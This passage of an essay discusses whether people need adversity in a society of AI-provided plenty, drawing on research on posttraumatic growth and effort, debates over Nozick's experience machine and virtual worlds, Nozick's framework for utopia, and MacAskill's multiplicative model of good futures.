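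One reason for the disagreement may be that researchers count very different events together. Bossert, Jayawickreme and colleagues (2024), in *Further exploring the impact of cumulative lifetime adversity on life satisfaction*, studied 1,009 adults and found that the type of adversity mattered more than the age at which it happened. Oshri, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthening through adversity*, studied three types of adversity among 11,878 young Americans. Those with low to moderate levels of family conflict had fewer problems such as anxiety, and those with moderate deprivation had fewer behaviour problems. Unpredictability at home was linked only to more problems of both kinds. Oshri and colleagues suggest that children can't learn to cope with trouble that follows no pattern.

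Animal experiments also suggest that control may be what helps. Seery and colleagues describe a study in which some infant monkeys could control when food and water arrived. As they grew up, these monkeys were less fearful and explored more than monkeys without such control. They had learned, without being hurt, that their actions made a difference.

Toughness would also be less valuable if machines prevented most disasters, because much of its value now is that it prepares people for them. It could still help people through a divorce or a failure of the machines.

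### Whether people really grow after trauma

Many people say that a terrible experience made them wiser or brought them closer to their families. Psychologists call this posttraumatic growth and usually measure it with a questionnaire on which people rate how much they have changed since the event. To answer accurately, they would have to remember what they were like before the event, compare that with what they are like now, and work out how much of the difference the event caused.

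In *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?* (2009), Patricia Frazier and colleagues compared students' reports of growth after trauma with measured changes. Students completed questionnaires about their relationships, their outlook and other areas in which people usually report growth, then completed them again two months later. In between, 122 of them had a traumatic experience. How much these students said they had grown was mostly unrelated to how much their scores had changed. Those who reported more growth had also become more distressed, while those whose scores had improved had become less distressed.

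Growth might take years to appear, and two months is a short time, but other evidence also gives reason to distrust the reports. Boals (2023) cites an analysis of many studies in which reported growth had little or no connection with depression, anxiety or quality of life, and was associated with more symptoms of posttraumatic stress. Cathy McFarland and Celeste Alvaro found in 2000 that people who had been through stressful events tended to disparage their earlier selves, which makes the present self look better by comparison. In a 2019 review, Frank Infurna and Eranda Jayawickreme argued that most claims of widespread growth rely on this kind of looking back, and that researchers need to follow people from before the event. Some researchers at a 2022 conference called the findings "largely illusory", according to Science News' *The idea that many people grow following trauma may be a myth*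 (2022).

People may still take comfort in believing they have grown, and some of them really have. For a society that could prevent trauma, the important question is whether people need bad events to grow. Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann (2018) combined 122 studies that measured a total of 98,436 people repeatedly. Self-esteem, relationships and a sense of mastery tended to improve after bad events, but also after good ones, such as having a child. The researchers found no general evidence that bad events had the stronger effect, and no real growth in meaning or spirituality, the benefits people most often attribute to suffering. In most of the studies with a comparison group, people who hadn't been through the event changed about as much as those who had, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

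### The people who don't report growth

Research on trauma also misses many of the people whom trauma harmed most. Suppose a flood strikes a town of 1,000 people. It kills 50, including children, who have no chance to learn anything from it. Another 250 are too ill or too depressed to answer a survey a year later. Of the 700 who answer, 420 say the flood made them stronger. A newspaper could truthfully report that 60% of respondents said this, but they make up only 42% of the town's original population.

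The same thing happens in ordinary life. Successful people who had hard childhoods write memoirs and give speeches about them, while those who ended up in prison or died young mostly don't, so audiences get the impression that hard childhoods produce successful people. *Childhood adversities and home atmosphere as determinants of resilience in old age* followed people born in Helsinki and found that those with more adversity in childhood coped less well with hardship in old age. A much larger study of about 200,000 people in many countries, described in PsyPost's *Harvard scientists tracked 200000 people*, found that people who reported suffering tended to do worse later on most measures of well-being.

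### Why people value effort

People may value hardship partly because it usually comes with effort, and there is better evidence that they value effort itself. In 2012 Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely asked some people to assemble a plain IKEA storage box and gave others the same box ready-made. The builders offered an average of 78 cents to keep their box, and the others offered 48 cents. In separate experiments, the extra value disappeared when people took apart Lego sets they had built, or had to stop before finishing an IKEA box. People seemed to like succeeding at a task, and none of these tasks involved serious hardship.

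But Louise David, Eliana Vassena and Erik Bijleveld analysed 170 studies in 2024 and found that the more mental effort a task took, the more unpleasant it felt. People avoid effort, yet they often value things more for the effort they required, which Michael Inzlicht and colleagues call the effort paradox. In a society where nobody has to make an effort, people might keep choosing easy evenings and regret it later. They could deal with this without bringing back poverty, for example by joining a choir or signing up for a course, as many people do now.

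Part of the value people place on effort may be self-justification. In a 1959 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, some women had to read obscene words aloud to a man before they could join a discussion group. They then heard a deliberately dull recording of the group and rated it more highly than women who had a milder test or none, presumably because they didn't want to think they had embarrassed themselves for nothing. Someone who has been through years of hardship has a much stronger motive to believe it was worth it. She may be right, but her conviction is weak evidence that other people should go through the same thing.

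### Leaving hardship in place for other people

If a machine could remove a hardship at no cost, leaving it in place would be a choice, and the people who suffered could ask for a reason. A physiotherapist who has a patient walk on a painful knee can give good reasons. The exercise will probably work, the patient is the one who benefits, no painless treatment works as well, and he agreed to it. A government that withheld a cure for malaria to build character could give none of these reasons. Malaria doesn't make most of its victims better people, many are small children who die, and people can learn patience in gentler ways.

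Leaving people ill so that others could practise compassion would be worse still. A patient might be glad that her nurse had become kinder, but she could reasonably object if the hospital had kept her ill for that purpose.

Yudkowsky points out that nobody designed the world to contain the best possible amount of pain, so it almost certainly has too much or too little. Anyone who thinks the current amount is right has to explain that coincidence. Someone who would leave malaria in place because people need adversity should be willing to say whether a country without malaria ought to introduce it. If the answer is no, they probably have some other reason for leaving malaria alone, such as a fear of what the cure might do. That fear may be sensible, but it is a reason to test the cure rather than to keep malaria.

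Adults who choose hardship for themselves are in a different position, because they decide what the experience is worth to them and can usually change their minds. A woman may turn down pain relief in childbirth, fast for a month or spend a winter in an unheated cabin, even though others might think her foolish. Such a choice needs more scrutiny if the person can't undo the results, or if other people bear them. A father of three who climbs without a rope also risks leaving his children without a father.

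People can choose some hardships only as a group. A farmer who wants neighbours to depend on one another at harvest can't have that if everyone else in the village owns a harvester. A group of adults could set up a village without such machines, much as the Amish limit the technology they use. As long as people can leave and still have a home and a livelihood, they don't seem to wrong each other, but they will eventually have children who didn't choose this way of life.

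The case for adversity looks strongest in childhood, because children are still forming their characters. Stonestreet claims that many children are anxious and depressed because they have had too few chances to develop strength by facing the right kinds of suffering early on. But she cites only a popular parenting book, and the research on children is as mixed as the research on adults. *Strength-based steeling effects in cascades of parenting adversity, children's emotion processing* describes one study in which teenagers with moderately stressed parents seemed to do best at the time, but the advantage didn't appear when researchers looked at later outcomes.

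Parents can let a child struggle without deciding whether a good life needs adversity. A girl learning to ride a bicycle will fall off and scrape her knees. If a machine caught her every time, she might never learn to balance or find out that she could get up again. Her father can let her fall because the pain is brief, she can see what caused it, and he is there to help. He has no similar reason to leave off her helmet. If a machine caught her only when she was about to fracture her skull, she could still learn to ride.

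In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that parents should avoid closing off choices the child will be entitled to make as an adult. His argument explains why irreversible loss is different from ordinary difficulty. A girl who struggled with fractions or lost a swimming race can still decide at twenty how much difficulty she wants in her life. If her parents refused a vaccine because they thought illness builds character, and she permanently lost her hearing, they would have made part of that decision for her. If they had vaccinated her and she later thought her childhood had been too easy, she could still take up mountaineering.

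## Whether simulated achievement and adversity can replace the real ones

Machines that could prevent every serious injury might also simulate danger for people who missed it. A woman could sail through a storm with no risk of drowning, or spend a month defending an imaginary city under siege. If simulated struggle gave people what real struggle does, a society of plenty could keep the benefits of adversity without the deaths. Whether simulation can do this depends partly on what "simulated" means.

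### Three ways of being simulated

An activity can take place in a virtual setting, which is a computer-generated world. It can have invented stakes, which matter only because people have agreed to care about them. It can also involve a false belief, when someone mistakes it for something else.

Virtual settings, invented stakes and deception do not always occur together. A man who plays online poker with his rent money is in a virtual setting, but he knows it and can really lose his flat. A friendly tennis match has invented stakes on a real court. In a surprise fire drill, the building is real, but the staff wrongly believe it is burning. People who dislike simulated lives often object to one of these features and blame another. For example, hating deception is no reason to object to a virtual chess club whose members all know it is virtual.

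### What Nozick's machine objects to

The most famous simulated life has all three features. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick 1974) imagines scientists who could stimulate a woman's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank. She would pick two years of experiences from a large library, come out briefly, and pick the next two years. Inside, she would think everything was really happening. Other people could plug in too, so she wouldn't need to stay out to look after them.

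Nozick gave three reasons not to plug into the experience machine. People want to actually do things, such as write a novel, and not just feel as if they had done them. They also care what they are like, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone long plugged in was brave or kind. Finally, the machine limits people to a man-made world and cuts them off from any deeper reality.

Nozick then imagined two more machines to supply what the experience machine lacks. A "transformation machine" could make its users brave and witty, but he doubted that anyone would use it and then enter the experience machine. A "result machine" would produce in the real world any result its user would have produced, which is close to what superintelligent machines would do for everyone. Nozick found such devices disturbing because they would live our lives for us.

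His objection is narrower than people often assume. When he returned to the subject in 1989, he asked whether a whole life in the machine could be the best life, not whether it would be better than a life of torture. He did not object to short visits, which might be pleasant or teach the visitor something. He also considered a machine that gave everyone the same illusion. He thought this less objectionable but still bad, because we want the world we share to be real.

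### What people choose

Many philosophers assumed that nearly everyone would refuse to plug into an experience machine, and that this refuted hedonism. Felipe De Brigard tested the first assumption in 2010. He asked American undergraduates to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, and then to say whether they would unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% chose reality when told nothing about their real lives, 13% when told they were really in a maximum security prison, and 50% when told they were really millionaire artists in Monaco. Weijers (2019) notes in *There's No Place Like Home* that only 24 students answered each version, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one student.

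Most of the students should have left for Monaco if they cared only about pleasure, and they should have left even for the prison if they cared only about reality. De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. Basil Smith replied in 2011 that this may not be a bias, because the students would lose everyone they knew by unplugging, and it isn't irrational to want to keep one's friends.

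In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) tried to remove the bias. He first gave Nozick's story to 79 people, and 16% said they would plug in. About a third of those who refused gave reasons that ignored the story's conditions, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction. He then told 82 people about Boris, a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. About 55% thought Boris would do best to choose the machine for the rest of his life.

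Status quo bias explains only part of this change. By Weijers's figures, support for the machine rose by about 16 percentage points when he cut distracting details from the story, and by another 12 when people chose for a stranger. Giving the stranger a life split evenly between the machine and reality added the last 12 points.

Boris's life in the machine was also much more enjoyable than his real one. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people which was better for the person living it. This time 73 chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls the study badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. This doesn't fully remove the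 flaw, since people who have to choose may find a reason afterwards. Still, both studies' results make sense if many people value reality but would give it up for enough pleasure.

Much of the reason people value reality may be that other people are in it. In a later survey by Weijers, 42% of 140 Americans said it would be best for them to enter a highly enjoyable machine permanently. Another 101 read a version of the scenario in which all their friends and relatives had already gone into separate machines, and 68% of them said they would enter.

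In experiments by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29% of people would enter the machine, 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and 89% would take one that improved their abilities. These results suggest that most people don't mind artificial help as long as they can go on living among real people and things. The popularity of the pleasure pill doesn't show that people would accept a false world if they could enter it without electrodes, because the pill changes how they feel but not how they perceive the world.

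### What these intuitions can establish

The value of reality is at best one explanation of why people prefer it to the experience machine. The preference also isn't right just because it is common, since most people want to be rich and that doesn't prove that a monk is wrong to be poor. Church Life Journal's *The Experience Machine Thought Experiment Expanded* treats our revulsion at the machine as a warning, but the revulsion could also come from habit, fear of machines or a sense of duty to one's family. Philosophers have no special immunity to such influences. In the work behind *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr found that they were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the story.

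Hedonists haven't proved their case either. De Brigard has taken a bolder position since his experiment, titling a recent chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). He points to virtual environments such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. But trading reality for decades of pleasure doesn't show that reality is worthless, just as selling a house to pay for an operation doesn't show that the house was.

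Participants in these experiments were also asked about someone who holds a false belief, usually alone. None were asked about a virtual world that they could enter with friends, knowing it was virtual.

### Chalmers on virtual reality

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that people could live good lives in virtual worlds. *The Virtual Society* (Rodley, 2025), a thesis that builds on the book, sets out how these worlds differ from Nozick's machine. Users know where they are, meet other people, can leave when they like and make their own choices instead of following a script. Because they make their own choices, Chalmers thinks they can be genuinely brave or kind.

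That answers most of Nozick's first two reasons, but not his third, because virtual worlds are also man-made. Chalmers replies that cities are man-made too. Rodley objects that someone in a city still sees the sky, and that her city affects the rest of the physical world. The difference is real, but it seems a weak reason to call a life bad. A novelist who rarely leaves her flat sees little of nature, and hardly anyone would say she had wasted her life.

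Chalmers also makes the bolder claim that virtual objects are real. He argues that a virtual sword is a data structure in a computer, which exists and has effects. Courts have sometimes ruled that virtual objects can be stolen. In 2012 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld the conviction of a youth who, with a friend, had beaten and threatened a boy until he handed over a virtual amulet and mask in the game *RuneScape*.

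Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman gave the most direct reply to this view in 2019, after Chalmers had defended it in a paper. They compare virtual objects to props in make-believe. When children pretend that a tree stump is a bear and run away, the stump and the running are real, but there is no bear. Likewise, the data in the computer are real, but the dragon is fictional.

If they are right, Chalmers can't answer Nozick just by saying that virtual events really happen. But achievement doesn't depend on who is right. Checkmating someone with a wooden bishop is an achievement even though the piece isn't a real bishop. Similarly, climbing a virtual cliff may take as much planning and nerve as climbing a stone one, whether or not the virtual one counts as a cliff.

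The argument matters more when the value lies in the thing itself. The philosopher Philip Brey points out that things that exist because people agree to treat them as existing, such as money and promises, can be fully real online. But a virtual apple feeds nobody, and a surgeon saves no one by operating on a virtual patient, however well she does it.

### Danaher's utopia of games

John Danaher, who helped develop the idea of the achievement gap, argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that people should let machines take over useful work and devote themselves to games in Suits's broad sense. He calls this a virtual utopia, mainly because nothing of practical importance depends on the results of the games. It doesn't require virtual reality, so a village football league would qualify. He prefers it to a "cyborg utopia", in which people merge with machines to keep up with them, partly because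 merging might only prolong the competition for work.

Danaher also borrows Nozick's idea of a framework in which people can found any kind of community and leave any they dislike, which comes from the same book as the experience machine. Virtual worlds would make this easier, since a thousand people who want to live by the rules of a medieval guild could start a new world without taking anyone's land.

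The most serious objection to this plan is Hurka's argument that liberating people is worth more than winning an equally difficult chess game. Danaher's players could become skilled, loyal and brave, but they would never free anybody. This is a good reason to think their lives would lack something, but a weaker reason for them to live differently, because the machines have already met the needs that would have given them more important goals. Their life of games should be compared with the other lives open to them, such as contemplation or rearing children, so Danaher doesn't have to show that a goalkeeper matters as much as a doctor once did.

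Danaher's players would depend on whoever controlled the machines, and anyone living in a virtual world would also depend on the hardware running it. Rodley notes that people would lose a virtual town if its servers and backups failed, whereas neighbours in a real town can still talk during a power cut.

### Stakes that someone can switch off

Bostrom's artificial purposes also have invented stakes. Like games, they rule out shortcuts. If a woman's goal is to tidy her garden herself with hand tools, a machine can't achieve it for her. Other people can also supply the goal. Bostrom suggested on the Clearer Thinking podcast that someone could deliberately make her own happiness depend on what a friend did.

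An obvious objection is that she could stop caring whenever it suited her. If a man knows he can call off the consequences of failure, it is hard to see what he is risking. A simple formula shows how far the objection goes:

real stake = the loss from failing or the cost of cancelling that loss, whichever is smaller

Suppose a player has spent 1,000 hours building a virtual castle, and an enemy burns it down. If she can restore a saved copy in ten minutes, she risked at most ten minutes. If the castle belongs to forty players and restoring it would wipe out a month of everyone's work, she has much more reason to defend the walls. If nobody keeps a copy, she stands to lose all 1,000 hours.

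So the objection works against losses that are easy to reverse, but not against achievement, because switching off the simulation can't produce a success. A marathon runner can stop at any moment and take a taxi to avoid exhaustion, but she will have failed to run the marathon.

People who want a challenge to have higher stakes can make it harder to cancel. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a woman vows to be sad unless her friend climbs Everest. She could use technology to stop herself from cheering up, which would give her friend real misery to prevent. But if she can reverse the change, the sensible way to help her is to ask her to do so, and the climb is necessary only if she has made the change irreversible.

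Milder commitments already work for some people. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account and told them they would lose the money in it if they failed a nicotine test six months later. About 11% signed up. Smokers who got the offer, including those who turned it down, were on average about three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't get it. The stake was artificial, since nobody has to risk money to stop smoking, but the smokers could really lose it. The low take-up suggests that most people don't want to bind themselves, even for a goal they may have.

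Commitments that can kill are the hardest to defend. Bostrom briefly mentions places where utopia would be suspended and the machines would rescue nobody. Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen if a climber in one of them falls into a crevasse and shouts that he has changed his mind. A safe word would let him call for rescue, but it would also make the mountain safe again. Without one, his agreement from the week before would require the machines to let him die while he begged for help. That agreement may show that he knew the risk, but it isn't obvious that it should outweigh what he wants now. The review notes that people would have to settle such questions through politics, which could itself be a source of meaning.

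### Four cases compared

Suppose four friends climb a virtual mountain. They know it is virtual, choose their own route and must start again from the bottom if they fall. In a second case, a woman has her memory of the outside world removed and lives through a simulated war, much as Astral Codex Ten imagines someone living for a century as Napoleon. In a third, machines tell a real town that its dam is about to burst, and 500 people stack sandbags for two nights, though the dam was never in danger. The last case is a mountain reserve where the machines rescue nobody.

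| Case | Real effort and skill | Real other people | Lasting consequences | True belief | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared virtual climb | Yes | Yes | Skill and friendship, but no injuries | Yes | Achievement and companionship |
| War with memory removed | Yes, unless it follows a script | Only if others are playing | Perhaps trauma, but no liberated country | No | Some skill and courage, and all the pain |
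| Staged crisis | Yes | Yes | Friendships and sore backs, but no rescue | No | Effort and solidarity, until people find out |
| Reserve where people can die | Yes | Yes | Yes, including death | Yes | Achievement, companionship and real danger |

The virtual climb keeps most of what the friends would want from an ordinary weekend in the mountains. They can still teach one another and let one another down, but they can't risk their lives for each other, so the climb leaves out one kind of courage, though perhaps less of it than one would expect. In 2018 Daniel Freeman and colleagues treated people who were afraid of heights with about two hours of virtual reality spread over two weeks. Their fear fell by about two thirds on average, while a comparison group hardly changed. The patients knew they couldn't fall, yet the practice helped them with real heights, so a simulation can train people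 to face danger even when they know they are safe in it.

The simulated war isn't worth it, because it causes real suffering without the good that might have justified it. Any terror and grief the woman feels are real, and a simulated wound hurts as much as any other. A soldier who helped to end a real tyranny could look back on the people he had freed, but when this woman wakes up, she learns that she freed no one. She also can't use a safe word, because she doesn't know she is in a simulation.

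When someone acts bravely in a simulation, it may not be clear whose courage it was. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Christopher Belshaw's worry that a machine can make extraordinary experiences convincing only by drastically changing a person's mind. A shy accountant who found herself commanding an army would suspect something. If the machine removed her shyness along with her memories, it would be hard to credit the accountant with the army's victories.

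Nobody in the staged crisis has lost any memories, and the effort and kindness are real. A man who hardly knew his neighbours may make lifelong friends that night. But he wanted to save the town, and he didn't. If he never finds out, he will be proud for forty years of something that never happened, which is the kind of life Nozick thought we wouldn't wish on our children. If he does find out, he may feel like a fool and ignore the alarm when the dam really cracks. The townspeople could agree beforehand to occasional false alarms, as office workers accept surprise fire drills. That would make the deception less insulting, but people who expected drills would begin to doubt every emergency.

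The stakes are the only invented part of the reserve, since nobody needs to be on the mountain. The reserve passes every test in the table, but it is also the only one of the four options that is sure to kill people if enough of them use it. The virtual climb offers nearly as much to someone who wants difficulty and good company. The reserve adds something only for people who think an achievement is worth more if it could have killed them, and no simulation they know to be safe can give them that.

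None of the four cases lets people meet a serious need that would otherwise go unmet, though in the staged crisis they believe they have. Simulation can replace much of the difficulty that machines would remove, but it can't make people's help necessary again.

### Opponents and victims who might suffer

A convincing simulated war needs enemies who seem afraid to die and children who seem to miss their fathers. The player's adventure is a real atrocity if these characters actually feel fear and grief, but not if they only behave as though they do, like actors.

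In a story from Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad* (1965), an inventor called Trurl meets an exiled tyrant and builds him a miniature kingdom in a box, with tiny subjects to oppress. Trurl is pleased because he thinks nobody will get hurt. His friend Klapaucius is horrified, and argues that if the subjects behave in every way as though they suffer, Trurl has no grounds for saying that they don't.

Philosophers disagree about whether Klapaucius is right. Chalmers thinks that a detailed simulation of a human brain would be conscious. Others think consciousness depends on living tissue, so a simulated brain would no more feel pain than a simulated storm would get anything wet. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, and behaviour is poor evidence because designers would be trying to make the characters seem to suffer whether or not the characters felt anything.

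Uncertainty about whether simulated characters are conscious matters because a simulation can contain so many of them. Suppose 500,000 soldiers die in a simulated campaign, and there is a 1% chance that they can feel. The expected number of deaths among soldiers who can feel is then 5,000, a risk the player could have avoided by playing chess instead. If the characters are conscious, ending the program might also kill everyone who survived the fighting.

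Designers could avoid much of the problem by having one system play every character, as a novelist does, instead of creating a separate mind for each. The characters may not need to be very lifelike either. In 2006 Mel Slater and colleagues repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a crude virtual figure of a woman, who protested as people gave her electric shocks. The participants knew that neither she nor the shocks were real, but many still became visibly upset, and 6 of the 23 who could see and hear her stopped early. So players may not need conscious victims to take their choices seriously.

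An actor is less satisfactory as a friend. Spencer Greenberg told Bostrom that talking to an AI would lose much of its meaning for him if it had no inner experience. Bostrom replied that some digital companions may turn out to be conscious, and that in any case people might stop asking whether they are. A player who agrees with Greenberg would want her comrades in a simulated war to be conscious and her enemies not to be. But comrades can be shot too, so the conscious ones would have to be people, human or artificial, who know the war is a game, have agreed to take part, and can leave.

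## Where the requirements conflict and how a society could meet them

People in a society of plenty could reasonably want security, real challenges, honesty and the freedom to live in their own way. These wishes sometimes conflict, and producing more goods won't resolve the conflicts, because a shortage of goods doesn't cause them.

### Four conflicts

Protection can limit the freedom to fail. Suppose every citizen has a secure income, and Tomás wants to open a restaurant that an AI adviser predicts will close within two years. If the law lets him borrow against all his future income, he could end up unable to buy food. Forbidding such loans would protect his income, but no lender would then accept it as security, so the restaurant may never open. A compromise would let him pledge only the income above the cost of essentials, so that he could lose his savings and his reputation as a cook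 but still buy food. Many countries already do something similar when they stop creditors from seizing a debtor's whole wage.

That works for money because money can be divided. A man who refuses an operation he needs to survive can't limit the risk to a part of himself he could do without. But people could at least choose how firmly their machines protect them. Laukkonen and colleagues think some people may want an AI system that simply follows instructions, while others should be able to choose one that supports their long-term development. A gambler could choose the second kind when he is calm.

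Lasting stakes conflict with safety because a loss lasts only if nobody can undo it. For example, forty villagers might spend three years repairing a medieval church tower by hand, only for a crack to open in the last winter. A machine could prop up the tower overnight, but if machines always did so, the villagers' mistakes would never matter. The villagers could instead ask the machines to get everyone out of the church and let the tower fall. The loss would be permanent, but nobody would be hurt. However, neighbours and later generations would lose the tower too, so it would be fairer to take this risk with one the forty had built themselves.

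Staged hardship conflicts with honesty. A false alarm about a dam is an extreme case, and smaller lies are more tempting. Suppose a twelve-year-old is stuck on a geometry problem and asks her AI tutor whether it knows the answer. If it falsely says no, she may try harder. But it could truthfully say that it knows and won't tell her until Friday. The problem would be just as difficult, and she could still trust the tutor next week. The lie adds something only if she wants to discover what nobody else knows, and even then she would be wrong to believe she had.

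Common institutions can also rule out some ways of life. Suppose a city trains every adult for a week each year to run the water supply, so that it can still stop using its machines. The 300 monks of a monastery refuse because they have vowed never to leave its grounds. Excusing them would make little difference, but if the city excused everyone who would rather stay at home, it would no longer be able to stop using the machines. Countries with conscription have often required objectors to do some other service, which discourages people from inventing objections. The city could likewise require the monks to copy the waterworks manuals by hand, in case the machines that store them fail.

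### Nozick's framework for utopia

Nozick thought it was a mistake to look for one society that would suit everyone. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he doubted that any one community would be best for people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra. A little survey evidence fits this view. The essay *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* reports that several hundred people rated descriptions of utopias, and no description averaged as much as 4 out of 5. The low scores could also mean that people distrust utopias in general.

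Nozick asks readers to imagine that they can create any world, with any inhabitants, but that the inhabitants can leave for worlds they create themselves. A man who makes himself emperor will soon be alone, because his subjects will leave for a world just like his but without an emperor. A world is stable only if nobody in it would rather live in another world they could imagine. In real life, the nearest equivalent is a framework in which people may found, join and leave communities at will. A community may ban private property or require daily prayer, as long as its members joined freely and can leave. Nozick thought people would find out what suited them by trying many communities and abandoning the bad ones.

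In the imagined worlds, nobody can stay in a community that would be better off without him, because the others would leave and form the same community without him. Machines could make this less harsh, since supporting an extra member would take very little from the others. But the others might also have little reason to want him. A bad-tempered man with no talents might not be welcome anywhere, so he would need a home and an income that didn't depend on any community accepting him.

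Children are a harder problem, because they don't choose the community they are born into. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the court had heard from only one of the three children involved. Most Amish children join the church as adults, but this may be because they like the life or because leaving is too hard with eight years of schooling and no friends outside. Nozick accepted that children must somehow learn about the alternatives, and saw that some communities would consider this harmful. A society that wanted children to have a real choice would have to insist that they learn about the alternatives anyway, perhaps by requiring enough schooling to live elsewhere and a long stay outside before anyone joined for life.

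Adults can also find it expensive to leave a community. Hutterites, a Christian group, own their farms in common. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to grant a share of a Manitoba colony's property to men the colony had expelled after they joined another church. An income that people kept wherever they went would remove much of this cost. But a woman whose parents would never speak to her again if she left would still find leaving painful, even in a very rich society, because the state can't order them to talk to her.

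The framework works worst for goods that need everyone's participation. Suppose 100 communities of equal size share a region, and 99 of them keep their populations steady to preserve its space and energy while the other grows by 2% a year. After about 232 years, the growing community will have as many people as all the others combined, without anyone breaking a rule about joining or leaving. The communities could agree on fixed shares of land and energy, so that a growing community used up only its own. But then its children would be poor because of a decision their great-grandparents made. A ban on engineered plagues leaves even less room for exceptions, since one community that refuses to sign could kill people in all the others.

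So a workable version of Nozick's framework needs a common authority to protect children, guarantee incomes and enforce a few universal rules. Nozick wanted a minimal state and would have rejected much of this, especially the taxes that might pay for the incomes.

### How abundance and consent could miss most of what matters

Even if such a framework worked well, the people in it might be making a serious moral mistake without noticing. William MacAskill argues in *Better Futures* (2025) that avoiding catastrophe is only part of making the future go well. He supposes, for illustration, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but that the future would then be 10% as good as it could be. Removing every threat to survival would add 2% of the best future's value, while making every future in which humanity survives as good as possible would add 72%.

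The case for such a low figure comes mainly from Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*. On their scale, a future scores 0.3 if getting it for certain is as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live almost as they like, without war or environmental destruction, and with very little suffering among animals or machines. They argue that even this society might score below 0.5.

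Even if everyone is content, a society that acts on mistaken moral views, such as the wrong theory of well-being, could lose most of the value it could have created. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists mostly agree on how to help people today, but their advice would diverge if technology could create new kinds of mind. A hedonist might fill the world with blissful beings who never learn or choose anything, and an objective-list theorist would think this wasted nearly all the potential value. But if the hedonist is right, a world of scholars and mountaineers wastes resources that could have supported far more bliss. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a society could make similar mistakes about how many people should exist, who gets the resources of space and whether inequality is bad in itself.

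Their model of how a single flaw can do so much damage multiplies the factors that make a society good. Suppose there are ten independent factors, such as freedom, happiness and fair treatment of animals, and a society scores 0.8 out of 1 on each. Its average is 0.8, but the product is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

so it achieves only about 11% of the best outcome. One very bad score does even more harm. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with six scores that average 0.78. Because one of them is 0.03, the product is only 0.021.

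Moorhouse and MacAskill also examine which moral views would count a pleasant society as nearly the best possible. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a wonderful civilisation that filled only our galaxy would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value has a ceiling, a smaller civilisation might come close to it. But they argue that if good and bad things count separately, even a tiny proportion of bad things in a vast civilisation could cancel most of the good. They find that a very good future is easy to reach on only a narrow group of views, which have odd implications of their own.

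### Objections to the multiplicative model

Some objections concern the formula. The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that scores between 0 and 1 can't represent a future that is worse than extinction. Allowing negative scores wouldn't fix this, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so a society with both torture and miserable farm animals could be rated as good. The post also notes that if there were hundreds of factors, the average future might have about 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a nearly best one. The post takes this as a reason to work on better futures, but it is also a reason to doubt the formula.

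The result also depends on how one counts the factors. Splitting freedom into freedom of speech and freedom of movement, each scored 0.8, lowers the product from 0.107 to 0.086 although nothing about the society has changed. It also matters whether the factors are independent. Suppose each of the ten is equally likely to be 1 or 0.6, so it still averages 0.8. If they vary independently, the expected product is 0.11. If they all rise and fall together, it is about 0.50, because half the time all ten equal 1. Some link between them seems likely, since a society that is good at noticing its mistakes should do better on many factors at once.

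The gamble also becomes hard to accept. Anyone who scores the ten-factor society at 0.11 should prefer a 12% chance of the best future, with an 88% chance that everyone dies, to living in that society for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. Those who think people lose nothing by never existing will also deny that empty galaxies are a terrible waste.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, argues that very good futures need not be unlikely just because they make up a small share of possible futures. It notes that very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed at flight.

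The model is most useful as a warning that plenty of one good can't always make up for a lack of another, as with oxygen in Anoxistan. The 11% figure deserves little weight because it depends on choices that nobody knows how to make.

### Keeping good options open

It would be risky to start building the best society if nobody knows what it looks like. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming instead for a viatopia, an intermediate state from which society can find its way to a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares society's position to that of a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but knows that a good education will leave her more choices.

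He contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians aim for an ideal society, which later generations usually find horrible. The other approach, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, is to fix the most urgent problem and then the next one. MacAskill thinks this gives too little guidance when superintelligence creates many huge problems at once, such as whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. His provisional list of things that would help a society with almost any goal includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He would add public debate in which better arguments tend to win.

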